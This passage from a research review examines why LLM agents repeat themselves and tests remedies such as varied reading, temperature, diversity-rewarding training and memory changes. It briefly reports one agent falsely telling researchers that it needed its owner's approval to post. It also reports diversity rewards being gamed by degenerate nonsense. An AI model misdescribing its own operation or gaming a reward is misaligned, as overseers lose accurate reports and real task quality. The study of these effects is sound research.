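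The researchers also looked for agents that were already unusually varied and then asked the owners what they had done. When inviting owners to interviews, they told several that their agents had caught their attention for being distinctive, which could have encouraged those owners to remember their own efforts as the reason. The survey covered only agents that ranked above the midpoint for distance from other agents, so it can't show what the owners of the most conventional agents do differently. All 11 people interviewed were men, and most worked in technology.

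A more basic problem is that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner wrote or edited a post. If the most devoted owners draft some posts themselves, part of the variety comes from them and not from their agents. Asking the agents doesn't resolve this. The researchers had owners pass on four questions to their agents, and one agent answered that it could not post a reply without its owner's approval. Its owner said there was no such step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

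If unusual material does help one agent, it could also help the agents that read its posts. The researchers looked for this in 439 weekly snapshots of communities on the network. When the share of highly varied agents in a community rose by one percentage point, the other agents' posts were 0.34 percent more diverse on average. A typical change in that share, from 2.5 to 6 percent, went with a gain of about 1.2 percent. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the calculation but distinguishable from zero in only two. News that gave a whole community something new to discuss would produce the same pattern. The effect is small at best, so an owner who wants a varied agent shouldn't rely on its neighbours to make it so.

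### Experiments that mix people and models

Two experiments did control who received outside input, though in both of them the input came from people taking part and not from reading.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, passed stories around a grid of 25 places for 25 rounds. Every grid started with the same short story, about a man who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it. In each round, the person or GPT-4o at each place picked a story from a neighbouring place and elaborated on it. One grid had only people, one had only GPT-4o, and a third mixed 254 people with GPT-4o. A separate group of people rated the stories for creativity.

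| Who wrote the stories | Average diversity | Change in diversity from start to end | Average creativity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.823 | – | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o only | 0.880 | −0.034 | 3.57 |
| People and GPT-4o | 0.860 | +0.098 | 2.33 |

The stories that GPT-4o wrote alone were the most diverse at first, but they became more alike, drifting towards dreams, dancing and outer space. Stories in the mixed grid started out much less diverse, but their diversity rose steadily and ended up the highest. Shiiku and colleagues' explanation is that people tended to keep the man and his keys, while GPT-4o tended to drop them and invent something else, so the mixed grid always had both kinds of story.

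This is encouraging for sustained input, because the people kept contributing to the end and the gain kept growing. But the score pools everyone's stories. A grid in which some authors write about door keys and others about the cosmos will look diverse even if each group repeats itself, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o's own stories became more varied. The score also measures only overlap in vocabulary. Each unmixed condition had 625 stories, the number that one grid of 25 places produces over 25 rounds, so there was apparently only one grid of each kind, and we don't know how much a second would have differed.

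Raters also liked the mixed grid's stories least on average, although the stories' ratings improved over time. Someone who wants good stories, not just different ones, might still choose GPT-4o alone.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) separated the model's contribution from people's, using a game in which players guessed a hidden word, such as "compass". In each of the game's ten rounds, one player made ten guesses, which were scored by how close they were in meaning to the hidden word. The best guess went to the next player as a hint. In the mixed games, each round's player was either a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random. Li and colleagues ran 200 games of each type.

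When Gemini played every round, only 37 percent of the guesses in a game were different words, compared with 58 percent in mixed games. Some of that increase came from the people's guesses, but Gemini's own guesses were also more varied and scored better in mixed games. The model, instructions and rules were the same in both kinds of game, so the difference in Gemini's guesses came from the hints it received.

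When Gemini played alone, it stayed close to the hint in 99 percent of rounds. If the hint was a musical instrument, its next ten guesses were likely to be musical instruments too, and the best of them became the next hint. When a person tried something unrelated and happened to score well, Gemini got a new place to search, though it presumably searched there just as narrowly. Its guesses probably became more varied because it kept receiving new starting points, as the toy model predicts for a varied supply.

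In this game, input from a different model also helped, but less than input from people. When Gemini split the rounds evenly with GPT-5.1 instead of people, the average best score was 72.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 87.8 for Gemini with people.

Repetition is probably easier to prevent in the game than in a long-running agent. The game lasted ten rounds. In each round, Gemini saw its own guesses from that round and a single hint from before, so it never had to overcome weeks of its own writing. The hint was also impossible to overlook, whereas an agent can easily read an article and carry on as before.

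A direct test would randomly assign agents with the same model, task and memory to several weeks of either varied, relevant reading or an equal amount of reading that hardly changes. No published experiment seems to have done this. The test wouldn't have to be very large. On Moltbook, the gap of 0.30 between agents and people was about 2.1 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is roughly 0.14. With that spread, an evaluator using one week of posts from each agent would need about 125 agents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.05, and fewer with several weeks of posts.

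## Does varied input repair the cause or hide it?

An experiment could show that agents with better reading produce more varied output without showing whether the reading had repaired the fault, compensated for it while the reading lasted, or merely masked it.

To tell whether varied input repairs the cause or hides it, an evaluator needs to measure both the effective number of subjects the agent writes about and the effective number of treatments, meaning the structure of a piece, the position it takes and the method it uses. The evaluator measures both before, during and after the period of added input. The figures below are invented.

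| Effect of the added input | Subjects before, during, after | Treatments before, during, after |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2, 6, 6 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Compensation | 2, 6, 2 | 2, 6, 2 |
| Masking | 2, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

Tracking subjects alone is not enough to tell compensation from masking. If an agent kept its new subjects after the input stopped but still used only 2 treatments, the problem would still be masked.

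### How to run the tests

The withdrawal test shows whether the added input repaired the cause of the repetition or only compensated for it. The evaluator stops the added input, lets the agent carry on with its ordinary sources and measures repetition again. The agent may keep notes on the added articles in memory for weeks, though, and the input hasn't fully stopped until those notes are gone. To find out how much of the remaining variety depends on the notes, the evaluator can run one copy of the agent with them and one without. The evaluator also needs a copy that never received the added input, because an agent's output can change over time without it.

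The fixed-input test checks whether the agent itself has become more varied by giving many copies of it the same source and comparing what they write. If the pooled output has become more varied but the copies' responses to one source have not, the extra variety came from the sources. This pattern appears in the research ideas that Wang and colleagues collected, where variety usually rose only when the papers changed.

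To check whether varied input only hides the cause of repetition, the evaluator labels structure, stance and method separately and ignores the subject. The check is inconclusive for some experiments because their instructions fix part of the answer. For example, Wang and colleagues asked for the same five parts in every research idea, so we can't tell from their results whether reading would have changed the structure.

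### One essay on three subjects

Imagine an agent that used to write only about AI. Its owner adds sources on beekeeping, tax law and opera, and the agent writes one essay on each. Every essay opens with a surprising detail, describes a conflict between tradition and change, and closes by recommending a balance between the two.

The added reading made up for the agent's lack of subjects but hid its lack of ideas. The three subjects have an entropy of log2 3, or 1.58 bits, which gives an effective number of 3. Embedding distance would rise too, since beekeeping and opera share little vocabulary. But the structure and the stance have an entropy of 0, so there is effectively one treatment. If the owner removed the new sources, the agent would go back to recommending balance in AI. If ten copies read the same article about opera, they would write ten essays recommending balance in opera.

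The owner could then ask for an essay arguing that opera houses should abandon tradition, or for a dialogue. If the agent does this well, it has a narrow habit that the right material can overcome, and articles that disagree about opera would probably help more than a fourth subject. If the agent recommends balance no matter what it is asked to do, more reading is unlikely to help.

Models do reuse structures in this way. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, measured it by treating each passage of a text as the answer to an unstated question, such as why officials are deceiving the public. Two passages are similar if each answers the questions that the other raises. For a passage S in one text and a passage T in another, the score in one direction is:

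```
sim(S → T) = average over the questions q that S raises of

     sentences in T that answer q
     ------------------------------------------
     sentences in T's whole text that answer q
```

Namuduri and colleagues made small changes to writing prompts, such as turning a boy who pretends to be an astronaut into one who pretends to be a pirate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash often kept the same structure and filled in new content. These are old models, and only 10 of the 100 texts were by people. The measure of shared structure is also rough. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human judgments of which passages match, while embeddings scored 0.29.

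*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested whether different inputs lead to different arguments. It compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. In one condition, the model received a summary of a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote an essay from that writer's point of view. In 16 of the debates, the researchers could compare essays that defended the same main argument and count how many supporting arguments were unique.

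| Who wrote the essays | Unique supporting arguments |
|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% |
| Models asked for a diverse set of essays | 22.9% |
| One model given different writers' positions (average of five models) | 18.4% |

The different positions roughly doubled the share of unique arguments, so they changed the essays' content as well as their wording. Structure changed less. Argument made up 89.1 percent of the paragraphs in these essays, compared with 71.5 percent for people, who used more explanation and storytelling. The comparison is partly unfair, because the *Times* invited many different people and presumably wanted them to disagree, while a single model had to stand in for all of them. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling.

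Stance needs to be labeled separately because embeddings can miss it. On a set of contested questions, answers from the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think had 78 percent less embedding diversity than its base model's. Yet a classifier that checks whether texts contradict each other found more contradiction than agreement among Olmo 3 Think's answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

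### What broader input does to each cause

When an agent repeats itself because its input is narrow, broader sources can repair the cause. If its search tool returns the same article every day, the agent will keep finding new articles without further help once the owner fixes the tool. The owner could instead leave the tool broken and send the agent ten hand-picked articles a week, but the variety would end when the owner stopped sending them. The withdrawal test should therefore remove extra help like these articles and leave the repaired tool in place.

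Self-conditioning is harder to repair from outside. In the earlier toy model, γ is the strength of the agent's response to its notes. If γ is 2, an agent with ten notes on bees and one on bridges writes about bees 99 percent of the time. Nine new notes on bridges would lower that to 50 percent, but γ would still be 2. One more post about bees would raise the chance to 55 percent, and the agent would eventually settle on one subject again. New material dilutes the agent's past output only while enough of it keeps arriving.

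Reading doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so varied input can't remove a trained preference. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity cannot be addressed while the model is running. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they changed whether Olmo 3 Think reasoned before answering but not what it read. A model with a strong trained preference can still respond differently when its context calls for it.

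### A narrow default and lost steerability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model's default behaviour from its in-context steerability. Default behaviour is what the model does when the prompt specifies no point of view, and in-context steerability is its ability to adopt a view faithfully when the prompt asks for it. A model with a narrow default can still be steerable. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch as soon as the prompt says the user is vegan.

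The researchers tested whether training that narrows the default also makes a model harder to steer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite sides of one of six cultural values. The researchers trained 12 copies of a model, one towards each side of each value, and tested them on held-out questions, including every question about work or family.

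They asked each question in three ways. With a neutral prompt, they measured the model's default answer. With a steering prompt, they described one side and told the model to answer accordingly. With a recognition prompt, they described one side and asked only which answer matched it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded for both sides, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 percent, not 50.

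The table shows results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. It includes a smaller experiment with political survey questions, in which the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

| Questions | Stage | Chooses trained side by default | Recognises both sides | Follows both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values | Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
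| | After one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Politics | Before training | 50% | 13% | 46% |
| | After one-sided training | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 64% | 66% |

The defaults start at 50 percent because each figure averages copies trained towards opposite sides. One-sided training almost eliminated steerability on questions about everyday values. Steerability fell about as much on work and family, which the training had not covered, so the model had learned a general preference and not just answers to particular questions.

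A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can no longer identify which answer fits, or because it can identify the answer but refuses to give it. In most of the steering failures, the model also failed to recognise the requested view. A smaller share looked like refusal.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the damaged models to recognise both sides' answers, without asking them to adopt either view. On everyday values, steerability rose from 0.9 to 95 percent, while the models still chose the trained side 90 percent of the time by default. The recovery was partial because the models could express the other view again but usually didn't unless prompted. An agent using such a model could respond to input that calls for the other view, but would still need that input.

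The experiment doesn't prove that failed recognition causes failed steering. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have directly improved performance on the other. The political questions also fit the explanation poorly. Before training, the model followed instructions much more often than it recognised the matching answers, and one-sided training then raised recognition while lowering steerability. Even after recovery, an average of 13 percent of the answers the models wrote in their own words were unusable, and in one of the 12 runs, 79 percent were.

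### Prose and other training methods

Most agents write prose rather than choose between two options, and steerability declined much less in prose. A language model rated free answers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neutral and 7 meant fully adopting the requested view. When Llama-3.1 had to argue against its training, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The same models almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test. An agent could fail a multiple-choice test of steerability and still argue for the other side, though less fully than before.

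The damage to steerability also depended on the strength of the training. With direct preference optimization, GPT-4.1 mini developed an almost completely one-sided default at every setting, but its steerability stayed above 80 percent at the weakest setting (β = 0.5) and fell below 25 percent at the strongest (β = 20). So a model with a collapsed default can still respond well to its context.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also narrowed the default when the training data contained disagreement. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, and at the strongest setting the default was still 93 percent, about the same as with unanimous data. With 45 percent of the questions reversed, it was 70 percent. These figures are less reliable than those for fine-tuning because the trained models put, on average, less than half of their probability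 on the two answer letters. When the models wrote prose, steerability did not follow the strength of the reward either, and the models trained at the weakest settings were among the least steerable.

All these experiments deliberately used one-sided training to isolate its effect. Developers of commercial models train for many goals at once, and many of their examples reward following instructions. The near-total loss in the multiple-choice test therefore shows what one-sided training can do, but not how steerable current models are.

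### Steerability in ordinary models

Released models show a smaller loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their instruction-tuned versions. A typical task gave a model several of one person's survey answers and asked it to predict the next, which requires the model to set aside its general expectations and adjust to that person. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7.

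The loss was specific to tasks of this kind. On eight tests of general ability, which also supplied examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. A model can therefore be good at using examples to work out its task but bad at using them to learn that a particular user differs from most.

*Spectrum Tuning* tests learning from examples, while Dierking and colleagues test obedience to an explicit instruction. An article in an agent's feed differs from both because it expresses a view without telling the agent to adopt it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how often models agree with a belief in their context that contradicts what they would otherwise say. Base models generally agreed at least as often as instruction-tuned ones, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1 percent more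 often than its base version. Agreeing more often isn't always better, since an agent that believes everything it reads will also repeat its sources' mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on steerability. Suppose an agent takes its usual view with probability d unless its material calls for another one. A share f of its material does so, and the agent then follows with probability s:

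```
share of the other view = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − d)
```

With d at 0.99 and half of the material calling for the other view, the results are:

| Chance of following the material (s) | Share of the other view | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 48% | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 25.5% | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.06 |

Every row has the same default and the same input, and only the model's responsiveness to that input differs. Varied material offsets the narrow default almost completely when the model is responsive, but with an unresponsive model, the owner could double the number of sources and see no change in the agent's views.

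### Retraining the model

Repairing the preference itself requires changing the weights. Spectrum Tuning does this by training a model on descriptions, each followed by several valid outputs from the same source, such as many poems in one format or one person's answers to many questions. The model can't predict exactly which output comes next, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible ones and adjusting as it gets more examples.

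Sorensen and colleagues then gave models 22 tasks with many valid answers and drew 100 outputs per task, without examples in the prompt. Averaged over the three families, instruction-tuned models produced 11.7 different valid outputs, and base models given Spectrum Tuning produced 36.7. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the already narrowed instruction-tuned models gave 33.4. This is a repair, because the outputs became more varied while the prompt stayed the same. But the researchers counted any two outputs with different wording as different, so some of the gain may be superficial. In a test with human raters, the method produced a larger number of distinct, valid answers on one set of open-ended prompts but not on another set with more specific requirements. The retrained models also did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones on general tests.

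Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer specify how often each view should appear. If ordinary training would give the views shares p and the developer's target is q, the best compromise is proportional to:

```
p^(1−α) × q^α
```

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target counts. If ordinary training gives a split of 99 to 1 and the target is 50 to 50, an α of 0.5 produces a split of about 91 to 9. In two small trials, the method moved a model's views on one value closer to the target while rewarding it for taking one side on another value. The practical version applies the target to many prompts together, so a model could meet it by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on others. That would be enough for an agent that rarely gets the same question twice, but the model might still fail the fixed-input test.

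### When an operator can leave the cause alone

If varied input reliably produces varied and useful output, an operator may have no reason to care whether the model still has a favourite answer. Most operators can't retrain the commercial models they use, but they can change an agent's sources in an afternoon. Post-training also has benefits. A judge preferred the Olmo 3 models' stories after post-training, even though the stories were more alike. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow default can also be useful, because it gives the model something sensible to do when nobody has said what they want.

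This argument is right for many agents. A columnist's assistant that gets good material every morning and responds to it doesn't need a repaired model, as long as someone keeps supplying the material.

The operator needs evidence that the output is useful as well as varied, and automatic judges may give misleading evidence. Kim and colleagues compared essays whose main argument was unique with essays whose main argument also appeared in others. All six of their automatic evaluators favoured the common arguments, in 59 to 75 percent of debates. Common arguments may sometimes be better, and the study didn't measure quality independently. But an operator who uses such a judge to select drafts could discard much of the variety that the new sources added.

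The argument also fails when the input stops or becomes less varied. A subscription may lapse, a website may block the agent, or a newspaper may cover one story for a month. The agent can then start repeating itself again, and an operator who has stopped checking might not notice for weeks. Varied input may also help less after a change of model, since the average benefit of reading papers shrank between two generations of open models.

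A shared feed causes a different problem, in which agents repeat each other and an operator who checks only one doesn't notice. Giving each agent information about its user reduces the overlap but may not remove it. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) had Claude Haiku suggest one research direction for each of 24 scientists, and 22 distinct ideas remained after near-duplicates were merged. At least 2 of the 276 possible pairs therefore matched. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people, so the same rate among 1,000 scientists would give about 3,600 matching pairs. Making the ideas more different isn't a full solution, because each idea must still suit the scientist who receives it.

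Varied input is least reliable as compensation when the sameness lies in an agent's judgement. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) gave 1,200 agents 24 different personas and had them judge the sentiment of urban settings. Agents with the same persona gave consistent answers, but changing the persona made little difference. Economic status and personality had small effects, and gender and political orientation had almost none. The personas were simple lists of attributes, and richer descriptions might have had more effect.

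Suppose a foundation uses a hundred agents to screen grant applications. Because every application is different, the agents' reports will differ in subject and detail. But if the agents all distrust the same kind of unusual project, they will all reject an applicant who proposes one. The foundation could check for this by giving every agent the same few borderline applications and comparing the decisions.

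## Which other remedies work, and on which cause?

Broader reading changes an agent's inputs. Other remedies change how software picks words from the model's probabilities, what the agent sees of its own past, the mix of agents in a group, or the model itself. Kong and colleagues tested thirteen kinds of remedy on their closed loops, including the inserted passages, and none reliably widened the range of coherent meanings. They scored each remedy by how far a conversation moved from its first ten rounds and how far apart separate conversations were.

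Most of these tests used only three conversations of 200 rounds per model, and the standard error of a typical estimate was about 0.04. Even before any correction for the number of comparisons, a remedy needed to increase the distance within a conversation by roughly 0.11 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. An increase of 0.11 is more than half of the 0.19 that the 1,000-round conversations covered, so a remedy with a modest effect could easily have seemed not to work. Kong and colleagues also changed one thing at a time where they could. If a trained preference and the agents' past output both keep a conversation narrow, removing only one may change little.

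### Working around a trained preference

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, where the provider allows it. At temperature T, the chance of picking each token is:

```
new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)
```

If a model tells one joke 98 percent of the time and another 2 percent, a temperature of 2 changes the split to about 88 and 12. In the earlier formula for typicality bias, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ. A temperature of γ would cancel this exactly if software applied it to whole responses, but software applies it to one token at a time, and it makes unsuitable tokens more likely along with suitable ones. Suppose two sensible tokens have probabilities of 90 and 9 percent, and 1,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1 percent equally. At a temperature of 2, the combined probability of the senseless tokens rises to 72 percent.

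Something like this happened to two of the four models Kong and colleagues tested. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words in Phi-4's conversations by about 36, but the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini used 21 times as many different words, and its distances also fell. Much of the text became fragments of several languages and computer code. An embedding model may give similar vectors to all such text, so the distances probably fell because the conversations no longer had subjects, not because they had all settled on the same one.

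Smaller changes in temperature made no consistent difference. Raising it from the default of 0.9 to 1.2 increased the distance within conversations by 0.06 for DeepSeek-V3, but decreased it by 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.08 for Phi-4. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction.

Another approach brings back the base model, which still has the variety that post-training removed. In conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn and colleagues propose, the trained model and its base model run together, and each token's chance is proportional to:

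```
√( p_trained × p_base )
```

If the trained model splits 90 to 10 between two tokens and the base model splits 60 to 40, the mixture splits 79 to 21. To keep the text coherent, the method chooses only from the trained model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 95 percent of its probability. If the trained model splits 98 to 2, the rarer token is excluded no matter how likely the base model makes it, so the method helps least where the collapse is most complete.

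Peeperkorn and colleagues tested five small models on 53 story prompts. Four of the models wrote modestly more varied stories for each prompt, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. An operator needs the weights of both versions of a model and enough hardware to run them together, which rules out most commercial models.

Verbalized sampling needs only a prompt that asks for several answers, say five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one. Software then picks one at random. A model that nearly always tells the same joke has to produce four others to complete the list. But the list can become as predictable as the single joke was. An agent that asks for five subjects every morning and gets the same five will run out of new ones within a week, unless it stores the old lists and asks for subjects that aren't on them.

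Related prompts help only partly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested them on story writing, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. In one condition, the model wrote several stories in the same context and was told to make them different. In another, it brainstormed ideas and then wrote from them. Asking for several stories together increased variety the most, but with every method the post-trained models' stories remained much less varied than those of their base models. Variety increased with model size in base models but mostly decreased with size in post-trained ones, so a stronger model may need these prompts more.

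### Training for variety

Retraining can change the preference itself, most simply by fine-tuning the model on varied examples. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of three surveys. With about 3,000 answers or more, all twelve combinations had median ratios within 10 percent of the human level. Smaller training sets could reduce variety. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but early in its training on one US survey it had fewer than half as many effective choices as people. It recovered as the training set grew.

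Small samples can narrow a model even when its errors cancel out on average. Skobelev and colleagues break down R, their ratio of model matches to human matches:

```
average R = 1 + ( variance + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i ) / Σ p_i²
```

Here p_i is the share of people who give answer i, and b_i is the average error in the model's probability for it. The variance measures how much the learned probabilities differ from one training run to another. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of the training runs produce a model with a 70 to 30 split while the other half produce one with a 30 to 70 split. The average error is 0, but each model's answers are less varied than people's. The variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so R is 1 + 0.08/0.5 = 1.16. The last term in the brackets can be negative, so a poorly fitted model can also be too varied.

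Springer and colleagues' models became less varied as they added fine-tuning examples. This fits the earlier finding, because fine-tuning makes a model's output about as varied as its data, and their data were standard instruction examples, which are much narrower than the text used in initial training. They confirmed this with synthetic stories, where models fine-tuned on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. An owner who wants to fine-tune an agent for variety therefore needs thousands of varied examples.

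Springer and colleagues' own method tries to make narrow examples harmless. It treats writing an answer y to a prompt x as two steps:

```
P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)
```

R determines what the answer will be about, z, and Q turns z into text. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Annotation-anchored training makes z explicit with short tags for topic, place, people and so on. During the initial training, the model learns to write the tags before each piece of text. During fine-tuning, each example answer comes with tags, but the model gets almost no training on how to choose them, so R changes little. The finished model answers a prompt by writing tags and then text that follows them. Given the opening "Once upon a time", one such model wrote tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, then told a story with that character in it.

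The researchers labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre, and averaged their entropies.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Accuracy on general tests stayed about the same. Both parts of the method matter. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06 when its initial training included no tags, and 6.48 when it answered without writing tags first. Only developers who train a model from scratch can use the full method, and nobody has tried it on a large model.

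Other methods reward variety directly, which is risky. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning during its conversations, using this reward:

```
reward = 0.7 ln(1 − s_recent) + 0.3 ln(1 − s_early)
```

The first term rewards a reply for differing from the previous two rounds and from the other agents' current replies. The second rewards it for differing from the first three rounds. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original version, but the reward doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense.

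This was the only one of the thirteen remedies that significantly increased the distance between conversations (by 0.26). The distance from the first ten rounds also rose, by 0.40, but most of that came from one early jump. Measured from the second ten rounds, the gain was 0.09 and no longer significant. The transcripts show that each conversation had broken down into a different kind of nonsense. One consisted largely of the phrase "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with unrelated words and bits of code. The conversations were far apart because they repeated different things, so the score rose even though the repetition had become worse.

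The reward can also include a measure of quality. A method called DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so nonsense with a quality of 0 gets no reward. But the model can still get a higher reward by giving up some quality for more diversity. An answer with a quality of 5 and a diversity of 0.2 scores 1.0, while one with a quality of 3 and a diversity of 0.5 scores 1.5.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which instead withholds the diversity reward from any answer below a minimum quality. During training, one model answers each prompt six times, with a system prompt that says only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The reward for answer i is:

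```
reward_i = λ_q quality_i + λ_d g_i d_i − penalties
d_i = ( 1 − highest cosine similarity to another role's answer ) / 2
```

The λs are weights, and the penalties cover excessive length, switching language and bad formatting. Because d_i depends on the closest other answer, five identical answers and one oddity earn a diversity reward only for the oddity. The gate g_i is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold for that prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold comes from scoring five answers by the original model:

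```
threshold = lowest + α ( highest − average )
```

If the five scores run from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. An answer that scores 3 then gets no credit for being different.

The paper compares MoDA with DARLING and with DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common bad ones. All three started from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. The first three columns of figures are average embedding distances between answers to the same prompt.

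| Model | Open-ended questions | Hypotheses from data | Next paper from earlier papers | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.132 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its own training recipe | 0.185 | 0.205 | 0.192 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's training data | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.541 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.198 | 0.233 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.547 | 0.176 | 73.2% |

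When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades. The original model gave 18 on its own and 16 with Misaki and Akiba's random-string method.

MoDA barely helped on the task most like an agent's work, in which the model reads earlier papers and proposes the next one. The papers may already have determined much of the answer, as when ideas written from the same eight papers came out alike. DARLING scored 0.541 for variety on this task, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33, so much of that variety was probably worthless.

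MoDA's 10-point gain in general accuracy doesn't hold in every setting either. With reasoning switched on, accuracy rose only from 75.8 to 76.8 percent. Variety increased even more in that setting, but the quality score on one creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The quality gate limits the trade-off between variety and quality but doesn't remove it.

### Reducing the influence of past output

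Kong and colleagues prompted agents to treat their memory as a list of things to avoid ("a blacklist, not a seed") and to make each message differ from it in at least three respects, such as topic, setting and format. The distance within conversations rose in all four models, by between 0.02 and 0.09, though none of the increases was significant by itself. The average increase was 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.019 if the models are treated as independent.

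The prompt may therefore have had a real effect that the separate tests were too small to confirm. The same averaging gives a gain of 0.085, with a standard error of 0.027, for running the agents in AutoGen, a software framework that chooses the next speaker as the conversation develops. Both results need a new test, because picking the best of thirteen remedies after the fact makes chance gains look real. With the prompt, separate conversations stayed about as similar to each other as before, so each may have moved further from its start while covering the same content as the others.

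In GPT-4-mini, removing long-term memory made separate conversations more alike, reducing the distance between them by 0.18. The toy model of bees and bridges would predict this for a model with favourite subjects. An agent's history keeps it on whichever subject it happened to start with, and without that history, every agent falls back on the model's favourites. Cai and colleagues got better results by wiping the chat history and keeping the files. Their agents had a hard problem to solve and could see how far they had got, so they didn't have to start the problem again after each wipe.

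Kong and colleagues also tried choosing a more varied selection from memory instead of removing it. Their method reserved 45 percent of the space for the last four rounds, 30 percent for rounds five to fifteen back, and 25 percent for anything older. It dropped near-duplicates, took one passage from each cluster of similar ones, and temporarily left out any passage it had used twice in a row.

The conversations did not move significantly further from their start in any of the four models, and in two models separate conversations became significantly more alike. The selection still drew only on what the agents had said. If an agent has ten notes on bees and one on bridges, balanced retrieval can help by showing it one of each. But retrieval can't produce a note on taxes, and once a conversation has narrowed, there may be little variety left to retrieve.

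Avoidance decoding acts while the model is writing. At each token, the software takes the 5 to 15 most likely candidates and scores them:

```
score = (1 − a) × probability − a × similarity to recent messages
```

The weight a rises when the model is less certain than usual. The similarity is the highest match with any of up to six messages from the previous three rounds. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, vocabulary grew, but the average distance from the start was 0.110, compared with 0.144 under ordinary sampling. The distance between conversations fell from 0.214 to 0.108.

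This isn't a clean test of the idea, because the software always chose the highest-scoring candidate, while the ordinary conversations included some randomness. Removing that randomness could itself have made the conversations more alike. An agent could also freely repeat anything it had said more than three rounds earlier. The method might work better with random sampling and a longer list of messages to avoid, but it would still need access to the model's internal probabilities.

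### Making agents differ from one another

Adding agents did not broaden conversations in Kong and colleagues' tests. With five agents instead of three, conversations did not move significantly further from their start for any of the four models. With Phi-4, separate conversations became significantly more alike, with the distance between them falling by 0.19. Conversations among a mix of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 stayed about as close to their start as those in single-model groups. Separate mixed-group conversations were, if anything, more alike than single-model ones, perhaps because each group had the same three members. However, Chen and colleagues got more varied research proposals from mixed groups, so the benefit of mixing may depend on having a definite task.

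The agents' readiness to agree with one another doesn't seem to explain the narrowing either. Kong and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity, which cut its bias towards agreement by 58 percent. The altered model even began its answer with "No" when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations stayed narrow.

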